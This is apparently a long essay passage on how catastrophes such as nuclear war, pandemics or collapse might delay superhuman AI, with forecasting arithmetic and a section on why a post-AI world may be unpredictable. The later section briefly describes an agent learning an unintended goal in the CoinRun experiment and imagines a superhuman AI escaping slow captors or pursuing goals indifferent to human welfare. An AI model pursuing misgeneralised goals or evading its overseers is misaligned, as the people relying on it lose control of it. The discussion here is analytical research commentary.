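The numbers are most reassuring about extinction. Hanson assumes that humanity could survive if a hundred people stayed in contact, since groups of about seventy seem to have settled both Polynesia and the New World. Rodriguez puts the minimum number of survivors between 100 and 1,000.

She judges extinction within a generation to be "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity dies, and still very unlikely if 90% die and a nuclear winter follows. She thinks it is fairly unlikely even if 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 people. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

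Part of her case is a simple calculation in which eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about one in 3,000.

Rodriguez acknowledges that her argument relies heavily on the groups facing independent risks. A drought in Peru won't kill farmers in Kenya, but soot in the upper atmosphere could ruin harvests in both. If some hazard had a 5% chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. Her conclusion probably still holds, because it is hard to name a hazard that could do this but would have spared eight million people in the first place.

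The survivors might not be the people AI research needs. Rodriguez cites the Franklin expedition, whose hundred or more well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. She finds hope in the one to two billion subsistence farmers who already know how to feed themselves. In a severe collapse, they would probably fare much better than chip engineers in Taiwan or programmers in San Francisco.

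### Relearning what the dead knew

Some of the people who built the atomic bomb worried about the loss of knowledge. Toby Ord tells the story in *The Precipice*, which Rodriguez quotes in her essay on stagnation. After the war James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked the university's librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about microfilming the most important printed works and burying copies around the country. Metcalf planned for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped the idea, partly because it might cause panic and partly because books would probably survive in university towns that no enemy would target.

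That is even more likely today. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries.

But people can fail to learn from what earlier builders left behind. The Roman Pantheon's concrete dome still stands, yet according to Rodriguez, builders largely lost the ability to make concrete until 1824. The inhabitants of the Torres Islands in the Pacific forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stuck there. Skills tend to decay in small populations because most pupils are slightly worse than their teachers, and there are too few pupils for one to turn out better.

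Rodriguez thinks that books make the difference. She is probably right about farming, hygiene and basic chemistry, but probably wrong about chip factories, because the crucial knowledge is often not written down. Living experts might not help for long. Hanson argues that a nuclear engineer's skills may be worth millions in a rich country but nothing in a poor one. After a collapse, an expert in chip manufacturing would have to grow food, and would have little reason to spend years teaching a trade that nobody could practise.

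The length of the interruption therefore matters as much as its severity. In the first years, survivors could live partly on leftover stocks, and people who ran the old systems would still be alive. Rodriguez thinks recovery would be much harder once that generation has died.

### Coal and the second industrial revolution

Earlier generations took the coal, oil and metals that were easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution would start with poorer deposits. Sulphur, the raw material for the most widely used industrial acid, would be harder to find than in the nineteenth century, although survivors could extract it from fool's gold.

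Coal looks less scarce than people often assume. In 2018 one surface mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, which Rodriguez says is twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. Survivors wouldn't need sophisticated technology to work such a mine, and in wooded regions they could make charcoal. Cities would also be full of refined steel and copper. Rodriguez guesses that the leftover goods would help survivors slightly more than the missing resources would hurt them. Hanson thinks the used-up resources "would probably matter little", because growth rates don't seem to depend much on how many resources a country has.

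Resources may not have been the main obstacle the first time, either. Farming began independently in several parts of the world soon after the last ice age, which suggests that it would begin again. Industrialisation began independently only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and historians disagree about whether Britain was lucky. Some think the Roman Empire and Song dynasty China came close, while others think it took a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. The fact that it happened only once can't settle this, because British machines spread too fast for any other country to industrialise on its own.

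### Centuries or tens of thousands of years

*How long until recovery after collapse*, part of a continuing review of research on societal collapse, divides the history that survivors might have to repeat into three transitions: from hunting and gathering to early farming, from early farming to a pre-industrial society, and from that to an industrial society. How long recovery takes depends on how many of these transitions survivors must repeat.

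Hanson thinks that even about a hundred survivors could return humanity to its present population and productivity within 20,000 years of resuming farming. He seems to assume that the population would double roughly every thousand years, as early farming populations did, and it takes about twenty doublings to get from 10,000 people to eight billion. That rate of growth is a cautious assumption for people with libraries, because early farmers had to discover everything for themselves.

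Rodriguez tries to allow for that advantage. She starts from a rough guess that a farming society takes 10,000 years on average to industrialise, then multiplies the speed by a factor for each thing that would differ after a collapse.

| What would differ after a collapse | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, minus used-up resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
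| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives her main estimate of 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did, the estimate rises to between 1,000 and 33,000 years.

Most of the speedup comes from the fourth row, on institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without it, the main estimate would be roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. The other factors hardly guarantee any acceleration.

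She also puts the odds of recovery at 97% to 99.99%, but this is only the chance that humanity would survive eruptions, asteroids and other natural hazards until recovery was complete. She takes the risk of extinction from these hazards to be one in 870,000 a year, the upper limit suggested by how long the genus *Homo* has lasted. The calculation assumes that people will industrialise again if they live long enough, and it leaves out everything they might do to each other in the meantime.

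Rodriguez wrote this draft in 2019 and 2020. When she published it more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably wrong. She also said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

### From steam engines to AI chips

None of these estimates is about AI. A society with steel mills and railways would count as industrial, but Britain had both more than a century before the first electronic computer.

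A small population is one reason AI might come late in a recovery. Hanson argues that larger societies can support narrower specialists, and so can make things that small ones can't. Only one company makes the machines that print the finest circuits, even with eight billion people in the world. If 99% of humanity died, the remaining eighty million might not be able to support any. Growing back to eight billion would take about 230 years at 2% a year, which is close to the fastest the world has ever managed, and about 460 years at 1%. A commenter on Rodriguez's essay doubts that the population would grow at all, since birth rates are already so low.

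A smaller world could still make cruder chips and use more of them, but it would pay for this in electricity and time.

Whether researchers could resume from stored work also depends on how long the interruption lasts. They could copy the surviving models and carry on after five years, but probably not after a century, because hard disks and flash memory tend to become unreadable within decades, often much sooner. Paper lasts longer but is impractical for storing large models. A large open-weight model can contain a trillion numbers. At one character per number and 2,000 characters a page, it would fill 500 million pages, twice as many as Metcalf planned to film. Much of the text that companies use to train their models would disappear too, along with the web servers that hold it.

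The most valuable thing to survive would be a few research papers. A single short paper contains the basic design of today's language models, and a few more explain how performance improves with more data and computing power. AI researchers spent decades on approaches that led nowhere, and as late as 2013 the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey thought cognitive science more promising than neural networks. Researchers after the catastrophe would know from the start that the method worked, at least as far as it had worked before, and this alone might save them half a century.

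### What happens over many cycles

The recovered society might also collapse. A simple model shows what follows if collapse and recovery keep repeating. Let *a* be the chance that a cycle of civilisation reaches superhuman AI, and *e* the chance that it ends in extinction or a permanent halt. If neither happens, civilisation collapses and recovers, and another cycle begins.

The chance of success in the first cycle is *a*. The chance of getting as far as a second is 1 − *a* − *e*, so the chance of succeeding there is (1 − *a* − *e*) × *a*, and so on. If *a* and *e* never change, the whole series adds up to:

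*a* / (*a* + *e*)

If *a* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1, which are illustrative values and not estimates, the first cycle contributes 50%, the second 20% and the third 8%, and the total over all cycles is 83%. With these values, AI would very probably surpass humans eventually, even though the first society has only a 50% chance of developing such AI.

The result depends only on the ratio of *a* to *e*. With *a* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.01, the result is still 83%, but the process takes 17 cycles on average instead of fewer than two. *a* would probably not stay the same through 17 collapses. Rodriguez thinks survivors would have the resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure about many times.

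The next table shows what happens if *a* starts at 0.5 and halves with every cycle because each recovery is harder than the last.

| Assumption | Chance of ever reaching superhuman AI | Chance left after one collapse and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| *a* stays at 0.5, *e* at 0.1 | 83% | 83% |
| *a* halves each cycle, *e* stays at 0.1 | 65% | 39% |
| *a* halves each cycle, *e* is zero | 71% | 42% |

The last column shows what a catastrophe would change. If recoveries don't get harder, a society that has collapsed and recovered once has the same chance of ever reaching superhuman AI as the society before it, but if they do, its chance is only about three fifths as high.

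In the bottom row, only success can end the process, but there is still a 29% chance that it never comes. Bostrom allows for this when he writes that the cycle must eventually break, with probability one, unless the chance of breaking out shrinks to zero fast enough. Halving *a* each time shrinks it fast enough. If *a* instead fell from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the chance of failing *n* times in a row would be 1/(*n* + 1). This approaches zero as *n* grows, so success would be certain in the long run.

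In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated such cycles in more detail. In their model a society uses up a stock of resources each year and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. After a dormant period it restarts with a fraction of the original stock. They ran ten scenarios for a thousand years each. In most of the scenarios that collapsed, the most important factors were how fast the society used its resources and how much of them it got back.

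In a scenario called Ouroboros, a society begins with a stock of 800 units and uses 1.3 a year, so it lasts about 615 years. It then lies dormant for 70 years and restarts with 35% of the original stock, or 280 units, which last about 215 years. If it recovered only 10%, the next society would last about 62 years.

The researchers make clear that these numbers come from imagined futures, not from observation. Their model is also more optimistic than it looks, because each restart brings back the same fraction of the *original* stock. If each society instead recovered 35% of what its predecessor had started with, the successors would last about 215, 75 and 26 years, and the last would be unlikely to build a chip factory. On the other hand, whether a society is active in the model depends only on its resources, so the amount of technology that survives a collapse barely affects the results,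 though for AI it might matter more than anything else.

So recoveries could also become easier. Later societies would have fewer usable mines, but they would inherit more books than earlier ones and a record of what went wrong. Hanson's and Rodriguez's evidence suggests that this inherited knowledge would matter more than the depleted mines for the first recovery or two, so a sudden halving of *a* looks pessimistic.

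### Would the survivors want AI?

Survivors who blamed technology for the catastrophe might decide to live without it. Rodriguez doubts this could last, because every group of survivors would have to agree, and their descendants would have to keep agreeing for thousands of years while giving up obvious benefits. Forcing everyone to comply would probably require the advanced weapons and surveillance they had renounced. Bostrom raises much the same difficulties for any permanent decision to stop technological development. He adds that tools powerful enough to enforce such a decision, such as worldwide mind control, might themselves transform the human condition.

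A ban on AI alone would be less demanding. People could have tractors, antibiotics and even computers without it, so the benefits they gave up would be less obvious, especially if they had never seen them. Rodriguez's point that people find substitutes for a banned technology is also weaker for AI. When countries banned blinding lasers, armies developed lasers that dazzle temporarily, but it isn't clear what could replace a machine that does nearly all intellectual work better than people.

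Vinge's argument that bans fail depends on there being rivals who fear each other, and after a collapse there might be none. The first country to industrialise might dominate the rest, as Britain nearly did, and it could then ban AI without fearing that a rival would build it first. But the country would have to stay dominant and opposed to AI for as long as people had computers. As computers improved, smaller and smaller groups could break the ban by following instructions still in libraries.

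A recovered society might well postpone AI for generations, then, but it is much harder to see how it could do so for ever.

### Better or worse prepared

If a catastrophe only delays AI, people might be able to use the time to prepare for it. Unlike in a planned pause, that would depend on what the catastrophe destroys.

Suppose that governments ban large training runs for five years but let companies keep making AI chips, and that the world's stock of computing power doubles every year. When the ban ends, the stock is 32 times as large. The first company to resume training could make five years' worth of advances in a single step, and researchers would have no intermediate systems in which to discover problems. New algorithms would also have accumulated, though probably more slowly than usual without large experiments to test them. To prevent such a sudden jump, some proposals for a pause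 would control chip production as well as training. Chipmakers might also cut production voluntarily if their customers weren't allowed to use the chips.

Suppose a war destroys 90% of the chips but spares the research papers. If the survivors can double their stock of chips every year, they need a little over three years to recover the prewar number. After that, they progress only as fast as factories can make more chips, with no sudden jump from stockpiled hardware. Better algorithms might get more out of each chip, but the early systems would still be weaker than those from before the war, and people would already have some experience with them.

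A recovery that takes centuries is more worrying in this respect. About 75 years passed between the first transistor and ChatGPT, which gave people time to get used to computers that were bad at most things. A society whose libraries explained how to build AI might make the same progress much faster once it could make good chips, and nobody alive would have seen a weaker AI system before. The libraries would also contain what earlier generations had written about the dangers, but people might not read it.

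The strongest advantage of a planned pause is that safety researchers can keep studying existing models and governments can negotiate. In a disaster, many of these people would be dead or looking for food. Hanson also expects people to cooperate less in a severe crisis, because they behave well largely to protect reputations they expect to need later. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one if his life depends on it, and others then stop investing in anything a thief could take. An agreement to limit AI would require countries to trust each other when people couldn't rely on judges and banks at home.

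A terrible war might instead frighten governments into cooperating, but the closest precedent is discouraging. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later.

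## How much the chance of catastrophe changes the forecast

A forecast that assumes no interruption becomes an overall forecast with one line of arithmetic. Choose a date. Let *p* be the chance of superhuman AI by then if nothing interrupts the work, *d* the chance of an interruption before then, and *q* the chance that superhuman AI arrives by the date despite one. The overall chance is:

P = (1 − *d*)*p* + *d* × *q*

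In the simple case of the commuter whose train might not run, *d* was 0.4, and *q* was 0 because she would certainly be late without the train.

These examples use invented values, *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.3. If *d* is 0.06, the overall chance is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.3, or 77%. If *d* is 0.40, it is 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.3, or 60%. The formula is equivalent to P = *p* − *d*(*p* − *q*), so the risk of an interruption lowers the forecast by the probability of the interruption multiplied by how much it would reduce AI's chances. Here that reduction, *p* − *q*, is 0.5, so each percentage point of *d* lowers the forecast by half a point.

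Both values of *d* come from published forecasts. They are far apart mainly because one set of forecasters counted deaths and the other counted delays.

### Counting deaths

The lower value comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Rose Hadshar and the institute published the superforecasters' median forecasts for global catastrophes, meaning events that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The table also gives the medians of the specialists in each risk.

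| Cause and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Pathogens, superforecasters | no figure | no figure | 1.8% |
| Pathogens, specialists | no figure | no figure | 3.85% |
| Any cause, superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

Each figure for pathogens is the sum of two medians, one for natural pathogens and one for engineered ones. Bridget Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers kept these questions out of the main tournament because discussing them might have generated dangerous ideas. Only seven specialists answered them in the survey afterwards.

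The superforecasters' 4% and 1.8% add up to about 6%. The specialists' figures add up to about 12%, which would give an overall chance of 74% instead of 77%. The row for any cause suits the formula less well because it includes catastrophes caused by AI, and a disaster caused by superhuman AI can't prevent that AI from arriving.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Most forecasters put the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombs dropped on Japan killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two events in 77 years. One team told the Forecasting Research Institute that such choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

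A newer survey gives another reason for caution, because it suggests that even good forecasters' medians for such rare events may be wrong by a factor of two or more. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. But the tournament's superforecasters had given 1.83% by 2050 to an event about eighty times as deadly, which ought to be less likely. The extra five years are too few to explain this. Different people answered the two surveys, and the tournament took place in the first year of the war in Ukraine, when some participants thought the danger was unusually high.

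### Counting delays

The higher value comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who in 2023 estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in wide use. This is a higher bar than superhuman AI, since a superhuman system that cost far more than a human worker wouldn't qualify. They put the chance of avoiding derailment at 70% for war, 90% for pandemics and 95% for depressions. Multiplying these gives about 60%, so the chance that at least one of the three delays transformative AGI past 2043 is about 40%.

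Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they are not experts on war, so they relied on other people's forecasts. Six superforecasters had given a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, which becomes 36% over fifteen years at a constant rate (1 − 0.86³). A forecast on Metaculus gave a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards the lower forecasts, then raised the result because they expected progress in AI to make war more likely. They settled on a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AI past 2042, which together give a 30% chance of a delay caused by war.

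Some of this evidence is weak. The six superforecasters estimated the chance of a conflict with at least 100 deaths, which could be a naval clash that leaves every chip factory running. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also cite a 71% chance of war over fifteen years. That figure comes from treating the share of international relations experts who predicted war in the coming year, about 8%, as the probability of war in any given year.

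For the other two disasters, they based their estimates on events that happen about once a century or less often. They cite a study that implies a 1% chance each year of a pandemic like that of 1918, or 18% over twenty years. They allowed only a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would push AI past the date, because vaccines might arrive quickly or the delay might be short, and another 5% for an engineered pandemic. They counted one depression in about 200 years that had slowed technology, which implies about a 10% chance in twenty years, and assumed that half of such depressions would delay AI long enough to matter. A rate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low.

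The two sources disagree less than their totals suggest. Sanders took part in the tournament, and he and Allyn-Feuer cite his team's median of 2% for a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. They treat it as a lower bound, because a nuclear war could delay AI for years while killing far fewer people. They estimate a 10% chance of a nuclear war between great powers and a 70% chance that such a war would delay AI past the date, which gives a 7% chance of both. Their concern about war is mostly about Taiwan.

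Lowering the threshold brings the estimates closer together. When the tournament question covered a pathogen that kills 1% of humanity instead of 10%, the superforecasters' medians rose from 0.8% to 4% for engineered pathogens and from 1% to 3.63% for natural ones. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used a threshold of a million deaths in a single year within the next decade, and estimated a 23% chance that war would reach it and a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would.

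Even that bar would exclude many events that could interrupt AI. One Samotsvety forecaster gave a 15% chance of a conflict over Taiwan, but only a 40% chance that it would kill a million people in a year. The experts Williams and Karger surveyed gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030. An invasion that killed 50,000 people and closed the island's chip plants would not count in the tournament, but it might delay AI by a decade.

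The two ways of counting also require different values of *q*. If *d* is the chance of a catastrophe, *q* can be 0.3, because AI may still arrive on time after one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count an event only if it delays AI past the date, so *q* is zero by definition. Using a positive *q* with their *d* would count the possibility that AI arrives on time anyway twice. With their *d* of 40% and a *p* of 0.8, the overall chance is 48%, lower than the 60% worked out earlier.

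### Distant dates and short timelines

For 2100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their chances of avoiding derailment to 90%, 95% and 98%, which multiply to 84%. More wars and pandemics will presumably happen by 2100 than by 2043, but a ten-year delay matters less when the forecast has decades to spare. As the date moves further off, *d* rises, but *q* also gets closer to *p*. Suppose that for 2100 *d* is 0.7, *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.85. An interruption is then much more likely than not, but the risk of one lowers the forecast by only 0.7 × 0.1, or seven percentage points. In the earlier example, a *d* of 0.40 lowered it by twenty points.

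The chance of catastrophe also changes the forecast less if AI is close, because there is less time for a catastrophe to interrupt its development. A 40% chance of severe war over twenty years is about 2.5% a year, or 23% over ten years and 12% over five. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if transformative AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably do so near the end of the period. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to use substantially lower estimates of the chances of derailment.

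If the tournament's 6% risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, it also shrinks, to a little over 1% between now and 2042, the year by which researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave HLMI an even chance.

A catastrophe matters most to a forecast whose deadline falls soon after superhuman AI is expected to arrive. For example, someone who expects it in 2041 and bets that it will arrive by 2043 would lose if a catastrophe delayed it by three years.

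### If AI progress makes disaster more likely

So far *d* and *p* have been independent, but progress in AI may cause interruptions. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that a country might attack a rival that was close to building AGI, to protect its own exports and military power.

In the formula, *d* should be the risk of interruption in futures where AI would otherwise become superhuman by the date. Suppose that 80% of possible futures are like this, and that any interruption means missing the date. If the risk of interruption is 25% in every future, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Now suppose that the risk is 30% in the futures where AI is on course and 5% in the others. The average risk is still 25%, but the overall chance falls to 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Taking *d* from a general forecast of war will therefore underestimate the effect of war if AI progress provokes it.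 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this by estimating the risks in a world already on course for transformative AGI.

The order of events also matters. Another Samotsvety forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and put the chance of a war killing more than a million people in a year at about 60% if superintelligence arrived and 25% if it didn't. But some of those wars would presumably start after superintelligence existed, so they couldn't delay its arrival.

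The same problem affects the newest expert estimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026, which used the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity. If AI progresses rapidly until 2030, the median expert gives a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one related to AI. If progress is slow, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe is 2%. But in the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, so a catastrophe during most of the period to 2100 would come too late to prevent that. For the years before 2030, the experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 1% with rapid progress and 0.08% with slow progress. The relative increase is large, but it would hardly change the forecast.

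Engineered pandemics are the other main worry, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts on the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median expert expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but the researchers then tested models and found that they already had.

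A later experiment was more reassuring. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to the internet and language models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Parry, Williams and colleagues found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters lowered their median risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2% after learning this result. The forecasters said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. Models have improved since the experiment, so its result is weak evidence about today's models.

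None of this translates directly into a value for *d*. Covid killed far more than 100,000 people and hardly slowed AI research, so most of the epidemics in these studies would not interrupt it. AI might also reduce the danger from natural pandemics by speeding up vaccines and treatments, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect.

### Ten steps multiplied together

The three disasters are only part of the calculation by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who multiplied ten probabilities, including 60% for inventing the necessary algorithms and 16% for making AGI cheap enough to run. They concluded that transformative AGI by 2043 was 0.4% likely. An obvious objection is that multiplying the probabilities of any long list of uncertain steps produces a tiny number, since even ten steps with an 80% chance each come to only 11%.

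They raise this objection themselves, under the heading "Is our framework a trick?", and identify two ways such a calculation can go wrong. It can leave out other routes to the same result, or fail to account for success at one step making success at the next more likely. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by imagining six hurdles and giving him a 50% chance of clearing each, although a candidate who had cleared five would have been likely to clear the sixth.

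Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are general enough to cover many routes, and that they estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. As a check, they applied the same method to 2100 and got 41%.

The check shows that the method can produce a high number, but not that the estimates allow enough for earlier successes. If the algorithms, cheap chips and robots all existed well before 2043, there would be less time for a war to intervene. The objection matters much less for the combined 40% for war, pandemic and depression. That total would be 30% if a war caused the other two whenever they mattered, and 45% if no two of them ever happened together.

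More than three of their twenty years have passed without a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or a war between great powers. Taiwan's chip factories are still as hard to replace as they assumed. They also wrote that a war involving the United States or Taiwan would probably delay transformative AGI by years, but the American war with Iran in 2026 did not stop Taiwan's chip factories. Their 75% chance of a long delay remains plausible for an invasion of Taiwan, but it is too high for American wars in general.

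Their assumption that AGI would come late in the period also looks less likely to be right. They doubted that early AI would greatly speed up technological progress, but AI now writes most of the code at one company that develops it. If AGI were ten years away and severe war remained as likely each year as they thought, the chance of derailment by war would be 0.23 × 0.75, or about 17% instead of 30%. The chance would be even lower for a war late in the decade, because the war would have to delay AGI by about seven years to push it past 2043.

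## Why the world after superhuman AI may be unpredictable

If AI surpasses humans, with or without a catastrophe first, the consequences are harder to forecast than when it will happen, and Vernor Vinge thought nobody could forecast them. Forecasts of human affairs rely on models of how people behave, such as what makes them buy houses, have children or start wars. Vinge argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives events, "our old models must be discarded".

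In his 2007 talk, Vinge called what follows superhuman AI "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". In his comparison, more information wouldn't help us understand that future, because we don't have the right kind of mind. He concluded that long-term thinking would be impractical in such a future.

He first met the problem early in his career, when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993 he thought that science fiction writers had run into an "opaque wall across the future". They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable future within a few decades.

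Vinge distinguished a mind that is only faster than ours, which he called "weak superhumanity", from one that is better in quality, which he called "strong superhumanity". To illustrate the first, he asked readers to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner could spend ten years planning an escape in about five minutes of the captors' time. We have some idea of what to expect, because the prisoner is still a recognisable person who wants to get out. For the second kind, speed may not be enough. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

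His comparison with the flatworm applies only to the strong kind, but speed alone would make forecasting hard. A human-like mind running a million times faster than ours would do about 57,000 years of thinking in three weeks, more than ten times as long as people have had writing. We might know roughly what it wanted without being able to predict what it would discover.

### Four reasons for not knowing

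People who call this future unknowable often run together four separate problems.

One reason is that we can't work out what a more capable agent will choose. A chess program that reliably beats you, as IBM's Deep Blue would, must make some moves you don't foresee.

We may also not know what the agent is trying to achieve. Developers train an AI system by rewarding certain results, but *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that a system may form goals only very indirectly related to its training objective. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this on a small scale in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program often ignored it and ran to the far right. Going to the coin and going to the right had been the same behaviour in training, so nobody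 could have told from watching the program then which of the two it had learned.

Past data are also a problem because they come from a world without such agents. Demographers can predict fairly well how many forty-year-olds a country will have in 2050, since all of them are already alive, and these forecasts have always been a useful guide to how much experienced labour the economy will have. If a company could copy a skilled AI worker in minutes, the forecast would still be right, but it would be a poor guide to how much work the economy could do.

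Finally, small early differences may compound. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks, where any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision. After twelve bounces, the uncertainty has grown about 244 million times, so an error the size of an atom is as large as the disks themselves. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. The arrival of superhuman AI might be equally sensitive if, for example, two companies with very different plans were a week apart in developing it. Vinge compared that arrival to an avalanche, which small things can trigger.

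Solving one of these problems may not help with the others. Researchers might find out exactly what an AI system is trying to achieve and still be unable to predict its next action. The pinball problem would limit even a superhuman AI's forecasts. It already limits human forecasts, so it is a reason to expect *less* predictability after superhuman AI only if events then move faster, with more bounces in each year.

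### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A beginner watching the world chess champion play an ordinary club member can't predict the champion's moves but can be almost certain who will win. Yudkowsky calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a reference site for which he wrote much of the AI material, describes it as being less confident of an agent's exact actions and more confident of their final outcome. The article explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

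It supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue in a position with 20 legal moves. You have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. Now replace Deep Blue with a program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

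Besides having a forecast of Deep Blue's moves, you therefore know that it is good at choosing moves that lead to winning. So if Deep Blue makes a move that surprises you, you have probably missed something and should expect to do worse than you thought, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

The method works only if you know how much stronger the player is. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, but in 1996 it lost its match against world champion Garry Kasparov by four points to two. It won the rematch a year later by a single point. Someone who knew only the program's goal would have had little reason to be confident about either result. But a gap of 800 rating points favors the stronger player by about a hundred to one.

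You also have to know the goal, and even then you can predict only what the goal covers. Nobody watching a chess champion can say how many pawns will be left at the end, because the champion will keep or sacrifice them as the position requires. If superhuman AI had a goal that did not include human welfare, we could be certain that it would succeed and still not know much about what would happen to people. And if several such systems with different goals competed, we could not use the rule that the stronger player wins until we knew which system was strongest.

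In a very simple game, however, even the moves may be predictable. Adults know the best play in noughts and crosses, so no machine can surprise them with a better one. Arbital allows for this exception where a domain is simple and closed enough, but few parts of politics or economics are simple or closed.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to establish the first of the four problems by logic alone. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even with full knowledge of its ultimate goals. His argument runs as follows:

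1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The proof shows that no person can predict every decision a superhuman AI makes, but a person might still predict many of them, as a beginner can when a grandmaster has an obvious checkmate in one move.

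The third step is also open to doubt. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all its computations on paper. In principle someone could, even without being good at chess. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second, the person would need more than six years to reproduce each second of its search. Yampolskiy could answer that a person with that much paper and time is effectively as strong a player as Deep Blue. But then the obstacle is the amount of computation, not a kind of thinking we are unable to understand, as a flatworm is unable to understand opera.

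A developer could quickly find out what an AI system does with certain inputs by running a second copy of it. But in the real world, the inputs include how other people and machines respond, which the developer can't know in advance.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will show a given behaviour. It may still be possible to decide this for a particular program, especially one designed to be easy to analyse.

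Most importantly, the proof covers actions, not outcomes. Yampolskiy accepts this. He says better-than-random prediction remains possible, and he cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on systems whose fine detail nobody can predict without running them step by step. The large-scale behaviour of some of these systems is still predictable, just as physicists can say how a gas will expand without following its molecules.

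He concludes that unpredictability will always prevent AI from being 100% safe. This follows if safety means foreseeing every action, but that is an unusual standard. An engineer can certify a bridge without predicting which lorries will cross it, as long as she knows the heaviest load it must bear. Nobody knows the equivalent of that load for superhuman AI, and the proof doesn't address this problem.

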